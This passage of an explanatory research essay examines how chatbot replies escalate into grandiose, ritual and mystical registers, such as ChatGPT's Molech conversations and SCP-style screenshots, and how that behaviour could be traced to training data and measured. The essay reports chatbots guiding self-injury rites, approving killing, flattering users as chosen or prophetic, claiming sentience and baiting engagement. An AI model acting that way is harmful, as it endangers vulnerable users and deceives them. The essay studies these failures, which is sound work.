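# Tracing grandiose and initiation-themed chatbot replies to their training data

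## The Molech conversations and what it means to trace a reply

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Training data attribution means trying to identify which of those texts contributed to a given behaviour. This is useful to developers because removing the texts behind a behaviour might also remove the behaviour. People have looked to training data to explain grandiose escalation, in which a model's replies grow more mystical or self-important, casting the user as chosen or initiated, or the model as a guide or an awakened being.

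A much-discussed example comes from July 2025. A man watching a show that mentioned Molech, a figure whom the Hebrew Bible associates with child sacrifice, asked ChatGPT for cultural background, and it gave him a ritual offering. Alarmed, he tipped off The Atlantic. *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) reports that the journalist Lila Shroff and two colleagues then had very similar conversations in separate chats, on both free and paid versions. Some began with a message as plain as "Hi, I am interested in learning more about Molech".

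ChatGPT generated chants, altar plans and an invocation to the devil. Some of the rites involved self-injury, and ChatGPT gave practical guidance and reassured a nervous user. One reply gave qualified approval to killing. ChatGPT named ceremonies, such as "The Gate of the Devourer", and kept offering more, including a printable PDF with a vow scroll, a calendar, and a script that the user could unlock by typing a set phrase. When a colleague remarked that this was much more encouraging than a Google search, the reply included the lines "Google gives you information. This? This is initiation."

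Landymore wrote in *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice* that a simple expression of interest was enough to prompt this behavior in most cases. The Atlantic's own account shows a little more prompting from the user. Shroff asked for help with a ritual offering and later told the chatbot that she wanted to make a blood offering, so some of the ritual vocabulary came from her. The named ceremonies, the talk of initiation and the steady escalation still need to be explained.

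### The Warhammer explanation

The Atlantic suggested that the language came from ChatGPT's training data, which covers a large share of the internet and probably includes pages about self-injury in devil worship. WIRED soon proposed a more specific source, Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop wargame set in a far future of endless war, with a huge library of novels and fan-written lore. As evidence, WIRED cited the spelling "Molech", a handful of ChatGPT's titles that nearly match titles in the game's literature, and the offers of PDFs, a format players use to share rulebooks.

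The idea is a reasonable starting point. *Blood for the Blood God!*, a research report on the game's themes, describes religion as everywhere in Warhammer, whose players can field battle nuns or daemons. Molech is one of the game's planets. According to BoLS's *Warhammer 40K* (2020), an article on a hobby news site, the battle fought there first appeared in a 1995 issue of the magazine *White Dwarf*. The Warhammer 40k Wiki has an entry for *Vengeful Spirit*, the novel that tells the story at length. So the game offers plenty of text in which the word "Molech" appears near mentions of blood, treachery and dark powers.

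But a piece of evidence favours Warhammer over a rival source only to the extent that it would be more likely if Warhammer were the source. In the usual notation, for evidence E,

odds after = odds before × P(E | Warhammer) ÷ P(E | rival)

and a clue that both sources predict equally well leaves the odds where they were.

The spelling is close to being such a clue. Bible Gateway's *Leviticus 18:21* shows the verse in 58 English versions, and 50 of them use "Molech". Five have "Molek", one has "Molekh", and only the Douay-Rheims and Wycliffe versions have "Moloch". If Warhammer texts always used "Molech" and every Bible version counted equally, the spelling would be 1 ÷ (50/58), or about 1.16, times as likely in a Warhammer text as in a Bible, which is very weak evidence for Warhammer. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, because some versions are much more common online than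 others (the widely read New International Version uses "Molek"). Warhammer's spelling varies too. Lexicanum's *Moloch (Sons of Malice)* describes a soldier of that name and points to a hive fleet also called Moloch. The spelling does count against sources that prefer "Moloch", such as Milton, Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* or Dungeons & Dragons.

In at least one of the conversations, the journalist typed "Molech" first, so ChatGPT only had to repeat it. The name may still have worked as a cue word, a word that appears in several kinds of text and can shift a reply towards the vocabulary and tone of one of them, but we can't tell from the spelling which one.

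The near-matching titles are harder to weigh, mostly because nobody knows how many to expect by chance. *Vengeful Spirit* is the twenty-ninth volume of a single Warhammer series, and in a catalogue that large, a name built from stock words like gate, blood and devourer will probably resemble one of the titles. A fair test would be to search occult handbooks, horror fiction and other fantasy games in the same way and count the near matches in each, or to look up the exact phrases in an open collection of training text. Some of the names also have an obvious older explanation. Since the Middle Ages, artists have often shown Molech as a bull-headed idol with its hands stretched out over a fire, so a file called "Furnace and Flame" can be explained without science fiction.

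The vocabulary in the passages that The Atlantic printed fits a manual of ritual magic better than it fits Warhammer, the source WIRED proposed. None of the passages contains a distinctively Warhammer name, such as Horus (the game's great traitor), the Emperor, or House Devine (the noble family of the planet Molech). They do mention Satan, an inverted cross, and sigils, the drawn symbols that ceremonial magic has used for centuries. One reply explained the cross as a "rejection of religious submission and embrace of inner sovereignty". Self-mastery of that sort is a common theme in modern Satanist writing, and "sovereignty" is a common word in contemporary spiritual self-help. However, Warhammer has sigils too, and the journalists who chose the excerpts may have passed over a Warhammer reference that they didn't recognise.

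Such material also has real readers. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT receives more than 70 million requests about religion a week. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, points out that the company has not explained how it recognises and counts those about modern Paganism and Witchcraft. A script with an altar layout is an ordinary request for some of these users, so a ritual format is weaker evidence of a game.

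ChatGPT's offers of PDFs reveal almost nothing about where the words inside them came from, because it tends to end answers on any subject by offering something more. It can produce a PDF of a meal plan as easily as one of a vow scroll. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) reports another of Shroff's experiments, in which she asked about headaches and ChatGPT kept proposing new relief techniques, each supposedly quicker than the last. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* takes its title from a nickname for the habit. In *New Paper on ChatGPT's "Praise/Prompt Envelope" and How It Keeps You Talking*, Grosser describes how ChatGPT wraps each answer in validation and a query. The pattern is plain enough, but he and his co-author Søren Pold also call it carefully engineered, which a close reading of conversations can't really establish. According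 to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, a later rise in such offers coincided with the release of GPT-5.4, and some users complained that the promised information never arrived.

Warhammer text may well have contributed to the Molech replies, but the three clues don't distinguish its influence from that of scripture, occult writing or ChatGPT's general habits.

### The SCP screenshots

A second case from the same month seems better suited to tracing. A venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies, which he took as evidence of a hidden organisation that had harmed thousands of people. Readers recognised the style. Wilkins reported in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* that the replies resembled the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose contributors write horror stories as jargon-filled reports by a research group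 that studies the paranormal.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Wilkins quotes, explained it as a loop. A model trained on a lot of text in one style is likely to answer in that style when a prompt resembles it. By Howard's figure, the SCP wiki has more than 30 million words, about thirty times the length of the Harry Potter series. The investor happened to use words that triggered SCP-like output. That output, in a genre its writers had designed to be compelling, led him to write more in the same style, which produced more SCP-like replies.

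Here the resemblance is much more specific. The newsletter Garbage Day described the typical format of an SCP entry, with its numbered documents and addenda from fictitious researchers, and placed an entry beside the screenshots. One of the replies referred to a "sealed internal containment event" filed under an archive code. Real incident reports use codes, and conspiracy forums often mention secret organizations, but few kinds of writing other than SCP entries combine the two with "containment", so the ratio in the odds above is large.

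The screenshots don't fully support Howard's account of the mechanism, because they show replies without the long conversation history behind them. Garbage Day adds that ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one chat to another, so some of the vocabulary could have come from the user's own earlier sessions, and another person typing the same prompt would not get the same answer. OpenAI's training data is also not public. sandsmark, in *scp-wiki*, shares a copy of the wiki, at about 20 million words, and suggests it for training "some version of GPT", so the text is easy to obtain. Any broad crawl of the web likely included the wiki or some of its many copies and imitations, but this is not confirmed.

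### How a chatbot is trained

Both explanations concern the text used in the first of two broad stages of training, but the second stage matters a good deal here.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) throughout a huge body of text. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the algorithm lowers the loss

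−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low loss requires the model to continue scripture as scripture, a recipe as a recipe and an SCP report as an SCP report. Nothing in this objective favours being helpful or harmless. If the text so far reads like a book of spells, the probable continuation is more of the book.

Post-training turns this text-continuer into an assistant. *chatgpt is awesome and scary you deserve credit*, by nmvg, relays OpenAI's description of how the first ChatGPT was trained. People wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained a first version on them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Trainers then compared and ranked outputs. In preference training, a developer uses such rankings to make the favoured kind of answer more likely, often through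 reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs with a high score. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, but it is where a chatbot learns when to refuse, how warmly to agree, and whether to end with an offer.

Willison quotes James Betker, an OpenAI engineer, who argues that models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge on the same behaviour, and that architecture and other technical choices hardly matter: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." This view supports looking for causes in the data, but it doesn't narrow down which data to examine, because the written conversations and the rankings are data too.

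An update from the spring of 2025 shows how much a model's replies can change late in training. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and its answers became excessively supportive. Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* describes how, before the company reversed the update, a user showed how easily the model would endorse the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet". The training text included prophets before the update and after the reversal, but the model's readiness to congratulate a user who claimed to be one changed.

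### Three questions in one

"Where did this come from?" can therefore mean at least three things, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

Tracing a reply can mean looking for text that resembles it. WIRED did this for the Molech conversations, as did readers of the SCP screenshots. Anyone with a search engine and a familiarity with genre can try it without access to the model. The matching text need not have been in the training set.

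It can also ask which text caused the reply. This is a question about a counterfactual effect: how would the behaviour change if the developer trained the model again without certain documents? Write D for the full training set and S for a source cluster, meaning a group of documents that share a topic, origin or style, such as everything about Warhammer. Let f be some measure of the behaviour, say the share of Molech conversations that turn into rites. The effect of removing S is

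f(model trained on D without S) − f(model trained on D)

averaged over several training runs, since chance plays a part in each. Resemblance is a poor guide to this number in both directions. The SCP wiki might match a reply closely and still have a small effect, if forum posts and imitations elsewhere in D would teach the same style. Text that looks nothing like the reply might have a large one. "Say: 'Write me the Discernment Rite'" is an odd thing to find in a book of magic, but rather like the commands of an old text-adventure game.

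The choice of f matters just as much. Suppose the retrained model still led users from ritual to ritual, but with names that sounded less like Warhammer. That would mean the game was the source of the names but not of the behaviour. An investigator who measured only the names would wrongly conclude that the whole reply had been traced to the game.

The last question is which training stage made the model likely to produce the reply, since a model can know a body of lore without being ready to perform it. When Warhammer fans at Wargamer asked an earlier ChatGPT about heresy in the game, it used the game's names and doctrines but replied that it did "not condone heretical activities" against the Imperium of Man, and declined to write content glorifying them "even if it's fictional". The Molech conversations show a similar split within a single product. When Shroff asked ChatGPT outright how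 to injure herself, without mentioning a god or ritual, it gave her information about a crisis hotline.

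## How an ambiguous word can pull a conversation into a mystical register

In the Molech conversations, a question about an ancient god led to altar plans within a few messages. Next-token prediction could explain this. A model learns to continue each kind of text in its own register (its typical vocabulary, tone and format), but a cue word such as "Molech" does not determine which kind of text the model is continuing.

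We can write the prediction as a weighted mix:

p(next | context) = Σ_c p(c | context) · p(next | c, context)

Here c is a kind of text, such as reference writing or fiction. p(c | context) is the weight on that kind, given the conversation so far, and p(next | c, context) is the probability of the next token if the text is of that kind. When new text is added, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the new text under that kind, then divides each result by their total so that the weights add up to 1 again.

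### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there are only three kinds of text. All the starting weights and probabilities below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Kind of text | Starting weight | Probability of the cue word | Weight after the cue word | Relative probability of a ritual-style reply | Weight after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.03 |
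| Fiction | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Occult practice | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 20 | 0.69 |

When the user types the cue word, we multiply the weight of each kind of text by the word's probability in that kind of text. This gives 0.0009 for reference text, 0.0008 for fiction and 0.0010 for occult practice. Dividing each product by their total of 0.0027 gives the new weights. Occult practice started with a fiftieth of the weight and now has the largest share, because the word is fifty times as likely there as in reference text.

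Now suppose the model happens to produce a ritual-style reply, which is 10 times as likely in fiction and 20 times as likely in occult writing as in reference text. That reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so the weights change again. After one innocent message from the user, reference text has gone from 90% of the weight to 3%.

The arithmetic doesn't imply that such conversations will escalate by themselves. Suppose the ritual-style reply has a probability of 0.02 in reference text, 0.2 in fiction and 0.4 in occult writing, which keeps the ratios the same. The model would then produce one about 21% of the time. Any other reply would lower the occult weight from 0.37 to 0.28, and the average over both outcomes would still be 0.37. So the formula can explain why a conversation that has turned mystical tends to stay mystical, and why two people who type the same opening can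 get different results. A general trend towards mysticism would need another cause, perhaps users who ask for more or post-training that favours enthusiastic replies.

### Where the picture is only an analogy

Nobody gives a model a list of kinds of text, and the weights it assigns to them can't be read from its parameters. The idea has been proved only in an artificial setting. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each training document has a single hidden concept and that a hidden Markov model (a simple random process with unobserved states) generates its words. It proves that, under certain conditions, a model that fits such data perfectly will infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt. Real web pages are messier, since a single forum post can quote scripture, make a joke and include a spell.

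Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar formula on a real chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant's yes-or-no answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the next answer was to fit it too. The probability changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. A formula with two concepts, the persona and everything else, predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. The formula departs in one way from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which n independent and equally informative examples would carry n times the evidence of one. In the fitted formula, the evidence grows as n^(1−α), so later examples add less.

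Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, are more sceptical. They tested the martingale property, which is roughly the balance in the example above. A Bayesian model's predictions should not shift on average when it conditions on its own samples. They found violations and concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian. Their tests apply to data whose order doesn't matter, which is not true of a conversation. Still, if chatbots break this balance too, a conversation could drift without any push from the user, though we can't infer the direction from this result.

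After post-training, a chatbot's starting weights would reflect both how common each kind of text is and how its trainers wanted an assistant to answer. A starting weight of 0.02 for occult practice therefore wouldn't mean that 2% of the training text was occult.

### Drift away from the assistant

Nobody can observe the weights, but researchers can measure activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A concept vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that tracks some trait of the output, such as flattery or grandiosity.

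Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, constructed a vector for how closely a model's current persona resembles its default assistant. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles, ranging from consultant and reviewer to ghost and prophet. For each role, a model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions to play it, which gave 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers that didn't show the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a role vector. They also averaged the activations when the model answered as itself. Then

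axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

and projecting a reply's activations onto this axis shows how assistant-like the reply is.

They also steered models along the axis by adding a multiple of the vector to their activations. When steered far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma both shifted to mystical, poetic prose, even though the prompts had assigned them sober roles such as lawyer or debugger. Qwen more often invented a human life story, but once, as a debugger, it wrote "I pray to the god of the code". For some models, then, mysticism may be close to the default once the assistant persona weakens, even with no occult word in the prompt.

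The axis measures distance from the assistant, not mysticism or danger as such. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than one playing an angel.

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations cause drift by having other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Helping with coding and writing kept all three models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it.

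The latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. However, some of the predictive power probably comes from the subject of the conversation, since a message about code is easy to tell apart from one about grief.

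The messages that led to the least assistant-like replies pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded an account of its experiences, asked for a particular literary voice (in one case, something that "hints at spiritualism"), or disclosed something painful. Practical how-to questions, technical questions and requests for editing had the opposite effect. A plain question about Molech's cultural background looks more like these, so drift along the axis would explain the later turns of the Molech conversations better than it would explain the first.

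In one test conversation, the user kept insisting that Qwen was more than a pattern-matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but its position on the axis fell as the user pushed back, and it eventually replied "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with activation capping, which stops the position from falling below its usual range, Qwen gave measured answers instead. This suggests that the fall in position is part of the cause of such replies. But the users in the main experiment were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

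### Features that oppose narrative to the assistant

A single axis can show that a model has left its assistant persona, but it reveals less about what has replaced it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines smaller components in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of about 65,000. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a tone or a topic.

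The researchers collected 42,500 short outputs in which Gemma answered as the default assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. They filtered out features that were rare, uninformative or tied to the exact wording of the prompt, then amplified and suppressed the rest and compared the outputs. Narrative features made the text more vivid and literary. Assistant-inducing features added typical assistant behaviour, such as offers of help, reassurance and mentions of being an AI.

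Some of these features oppose each other. When the researchers suppressed certain narrative features, Gemma started to comment on the story or character as an assistant would, or made the character talk like an assistant. Suppressing certain assistant-inducing features made the text more like a narrative. No other pair of groups had this relationship. But only 11 of the 92 narrative features and 4 of the 15 assistant-inducing ones showed it, so storytelling and assistance don't simply exclude each other.

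The four characters kept much of the assistant's usual behavior. A feature that makes Gemma validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character. ChatGPT was similarly reassuring and eager to help in the Molech conversations.

Danilov and colleagues also describe an "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model writes from inside a character or story. Feature 133, one of two they associate with the mode, was active in every story and in 45–100% of the role-play samples, depending on the character, but in only 4.3% of the assistant samples. Among those, the rate was highest when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and it was about 6% for playful messages. Gemma sometimes responded to such messages with stage directions or theatrical wording, though the user hadn't asked for a story. In another test, over several turns, Gemma entered the mode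 at once, while Llama-3.1-8B entered it gradually.

The researchers conclude that evocative wording from the user can also trigger the mode. That is the closest these experiments come to a cue-word effect, but they varied the user's emotions, not the ambiguity of a name. It would be easy to check whether feature 133 is more active after "Molech" than after the name of a god who appears less often in fiction.

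### Long conversations with real users

Fifteen turns is short compared with some real conversations, which run to thousands of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the model is known, it was usually GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, and a Gemini model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched the relevant codes.

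More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, meaning they agreed with users and flattered them. In 37.5%, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. Six of the 19 logs involved verbal or behavioural rituals. One user started by writing stories about cosmology, developed a new form of mysticism, had the chatbot play a prophet, and eventually identified the chatbot with one of the beings in the texts. As in the worked example, fiction and occult practice share enough vocabulary that a conversation can pass from one to the other without an obvious break.

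These percentages don't show how common such behaviour is among chatbot users in general. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Even for these 19 people, the figures may be too high. In a check on 280 randomly chosen pairs of a message and a code, the Gemini model labelled 49 as matches, but a majority of human raters found only 25.

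Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 users to estimate what keeps a delusion going. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that later messages will do so. This effect starts at β and fades over t turns as β·e^(−λt). A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot (β = 5.68), but it halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's messages had a weaker effect on its own later messages (β = 1.25), but that effect took about 2.5 turns to halve. New delusional messages often arrived before the effect of earlier ones had faded, so the chatbot's influence on itself accumulated. On average, it was the largest of the four influences that the user and chatbot had on themselves and each other.

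We would expect this if each ritual-style reply made the next one more likely, as in the worked example. It is also compatible with the finding that the latest user message predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis, because a user's influence can be strong but brief. But the data are observational, and a topic that lasts ten turns would make early and late replies resemble each other even if neither affected the other.

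Sycophancy could provide the push that the mixture formula lacks. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between a true and a false belief. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief. The bot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it reports whatever best supports her opinion, true or not. Otherwise it honestly reports one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes every report is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. Over 10,000 conversations for each value of π, the share of users who became at least 99% confident of the false belief rose from almost none at π = 0 to half at π = 1. Restricting the bot to true statements and making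 the user aware of possible sycophancy each reduced the problem, but even together they didn't remove it. The simulation shows that such a loop doesn't require a gullible user, but it doesn't measure how often the loop occurs in practice.

### Turning escalation into a score

To trace grandiose escalation to training data, researchers first need to express it as a number, the f in the formula for a counterfactual effect. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) provide a useful method in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns between a simulated user and either ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5. Graders marked each reply for eight behaviours, including sycophancy, escalation and delusion reinforcement, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The score for a behaviour is its total strength divided by the number of turns. Two human graders agreed only moderately,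 with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours, so a score should come from several graders or from a model whose judgements people have checked.

A rubric for grandiose escalation could have separate scores for casting the user as chosen or initiated, for casting the model as a guide or awakened being, and for mystical language that the user didn't ask for. Separate scores would show which of these a change in the training data affects. Moore and colleagues required their Gemini judge to quote the words that supported each score, which makes the judge's mistakes easier to find.

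The next step is to compare conversations that differ only in the cue word:

effect of the cue = average of (score with the cue word − score with a control word)

where the average runs over many prompts, turns and repeated samples. One control could replace Molech with Nabu, the Babylonian god of writing. A second could ask about Aztec human sacrifice, which keeps the grim subject but drops the name. If only "Molech" produced initiations, the name would be a better explanation than the subject.

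Pairing also limits the effect of the judge's errors. On random messages, the Gemini judge caught 76% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest. If those rates were the same with and without the cue word, the measured difference would be 64% (0.76 − 0.12) of the true difference, and the errors wouldn't create a difference where none existed. The rates might not be the same, since the judge could itself associate "Molech" with the occult, so masking the name before scoring would be sensible.

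The score should cover several turns, with neutral follow-ups such as "Tell me more", so that the user doesn't supply the ritual vocabulary. Reporting the first turn and the later trend separately also helps, because an average can hide differences in timing. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly early in the conversation and ChatGPT-5 mostly near the end.

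Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply. A researcher could insert a ritual-style reply into one copy of a conversation history and a plain reply into another, then count the turns until the two conversations' scores meet. Because the researcher chooses the reply, this would directly test whether a chatbot's own words keep the escalation going. Chat logs provide only suggestive evidence of this.

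All of these measurements need a fixed version of the model. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat app. ChatGPT-5, also tested through the API, showed about ten times more negative than positive behaviour in August 2025 and roughly the reverse in October.

Attribution methods use the score in different ways. A researcher who searches the training text needs it to choose which replies to trace, and one who removes data and retrains can compare the scores before and after. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing data without retraining, need a quantity that changes smoothly as the model's parameters change. A judge's verdict on a finished reply doesn't provide one directly. A common-sense substitute is to fix two replies to the same prompt and compute

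log p(ritual-style reply | prompt) − log p(plain reply | prompt)

This is easy to calculate, but it depends on the wording of two particular replies, so researchers should first check that it rises and falls with the judged score.

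## Removing data and retraining the model

Once grandiose escalation has a score, the most direct way to find out whether a group of documents contributes to it is to train the model again without them. Researchers call this data ablation. It measures the counterfactual effect of a source cluster C on a behaviour score B directly:

effect of C = mean of B over models trained on D − mean of B over models trained on D without C

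D is again the full training set. The order of subtraction is reversed from earlier, so a positive number means the cluster makes the behaviour more common. If 12% of conversations turn grandiose after training on all of D, and 9% after training without occult manuals, the effect of the manuals is 3 percentage points.

Averaging is necessary because the parameters start at random values and the documents arrive in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and compare the distributions with and without some of the data. These distributions can differ in more than their means. In a small regression problem, removing a single data point shifted the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more from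 run to run. That could matter to a company that trains and releases a single large model, since that model may be far from the average.

Retraining is also the standard by which researchers judge influence functions. A text search can suggest which clusters to remove, but it doesn't estimate the effect of removing them.

### Why removing one document reveals little

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured how much training on a particular document improves a model's predictions of its text. For each of three collections of about 2 million documents, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the collection. They then compared how accurately the models predicted a document's text when it was in their training data and when it wasn't. The difference was 65 percentage points for one announcement written entirely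 in capitals, but less than 4 for stock-market articles written from a template.

The template articles had so little effect because a model that missed one of them had usually seen others. If a document has ten near-copies, the chance that a random quarter of the collection contains none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-copies, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of copies and the document's effect. Similarly, if hundreds of websites have copied a ritual, we expect that removing one page would change almost nothing, though removing all of them might change a lot.

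Whole clusters can also substitute for each other. Suppose occult manuals and New Age writing each contain enough about initiations for a model to learn to perform them. Removing either cluster alone would leave the score at 12%, while removing both would lower it to, say, 4%. An investigator who removed one cluster at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) contains a possible real case of data sources substituting for each other, in ablations of the preference-training data for the open model OLMo-3.1-32B. The paper measures a form of introspection as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. The model scored 14.4 points with all eight domains of data and 14.2 without the code data, but training on code alone still gave 8.3, compared with 3.8 for safety data alone. Multilingual data alone gave 14.9, about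 the same as all the data together, yet the model still scored 8.3 without it. Each figure is uncertain by about 2 points, so the small differences mean little. The larger ones are a good reason to remove suspected clusters in pairs as well as one at a time, and to try keeping one suspected cluster while removing all the others.

### Deciding what belongs in a cluster

The Molech and SCP conversations suggest several candidates: occult manuals, game fiction (including Warhammer), SCP-style fiction, New Age writing, and stories about AI systems that awaken. None of these is labelled in a web crawl.

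The simplest way to find the documents to remove is by web domain. Removing everything on the SCP wiki's site would be easy, but it would miss copies and imitations elsewhere, and New Age writing has no central site. In 200 billion tokens of web text, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

Wettig and colleagues used classifiers to sort web pages. They listed 24 topics and 24 formats, had large language models label a sample of pages, and trained much smaller models on those labels to classify the whole collection. Their categories are too broad for our purpose. "Religion" includes spirituality, so a Bible commentary, a guide to crystals and a book of spells would probably all fall under it. Combining topics with formats would help, since a religious tutorial is much more likely than a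 sermon to be a ritual manual. To get finer categories, a researcher could repeat the procedure within one category, as Wettig and colleagues suggest, using a label such as "gives instructions for a ritual".

Clustering documents by their embeddings doesn't require choosing categories in advance. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar documents get similar numbers, and an algorithm then groups documents whose numbers are close. When Wettig and colleagues tried this, the groups matched their topic categories much better than their format categories (the normalised mutual information was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for formats, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). That is a drawback here because the format of ChatGPT's replies is what made them so strange, and clusters based mostly on topic could group an encyclopedia entry on Molech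 with an invocation of him.

The result can depend on how wide a cluster of documents is removed. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) studied how two open models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, learn facts such as the capital of France. They took saved versions from early in training, altered the next batch of data, and trained on it for a few hundred steps. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact (France and Paris, for example), which were at most 4.7% of the documents, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half eliminated the learning, but it also removed 17% to 44% of the original data.

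Removing only a narrow cluster of occult manuals might have a small effect because most of the relevant text is elsewhere, in novels and forum posts. Removing a very wide cluster would change the model in so many ways that a fall in the score would be hard to interpret. It makes sense to try at least two widths, and to have people read samples of both what the classifier kept and what it removed.

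### Running the comparison

The basic experiment compares models trained on the full dataset, models trained without the cluster, and models trained without a random set of documents of the same total length. The random removal shows whether losing that much text is enough to change the score, whatever the text is about. Researchers can repeat some of the remaining documents in each reduced dataset so that every model trains on the same amount of text.

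All the models then need identical post-training to turn them into chatbots. (Varying the post-training as well would show how much each stage contributes.) Finally, every model goes through the same test conversations, and a judge scores the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Scoring the retrained model on something unrelated is also useful. If removing occult manuals also made the model worse at arithmetic, the fall in grandiosity might only be a symptom of general damage. Nadkarni and colleagues checked facts they hadn't targeted and found that accuracy on those hardly changed.

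In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to running such an experiment on one of our candidate clusters. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about AI, which they identified using a blocklist of terms. The blocklist caught general discussion of AI and also text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, together 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They then described situations to the models and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. On questions based on articles and similar sources, the model trained on all the data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

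These are large gaps, and they make it more plausible that stories about awakened AI could affect how a chatbot describes itself. But the main comparison doesn't include a model trained with randomly chosen data removed, and the blocklist is so broad that we can't tell whether fiction or technical writing was responsible. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, which was too much computing time for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs. Their error bars come from rewording the prompts and don't include variation between training runs.

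### How many runs are enough

Suppose 12% of conversations turn grandiose when researchers remove random text and 9% when they remove occult manuals, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. I invented these numbers, but the spread is realistic.

 

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found standard deviations of up to 2 points in benchmark accuracy between runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. With n runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

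√(2²/n + 2²/n)

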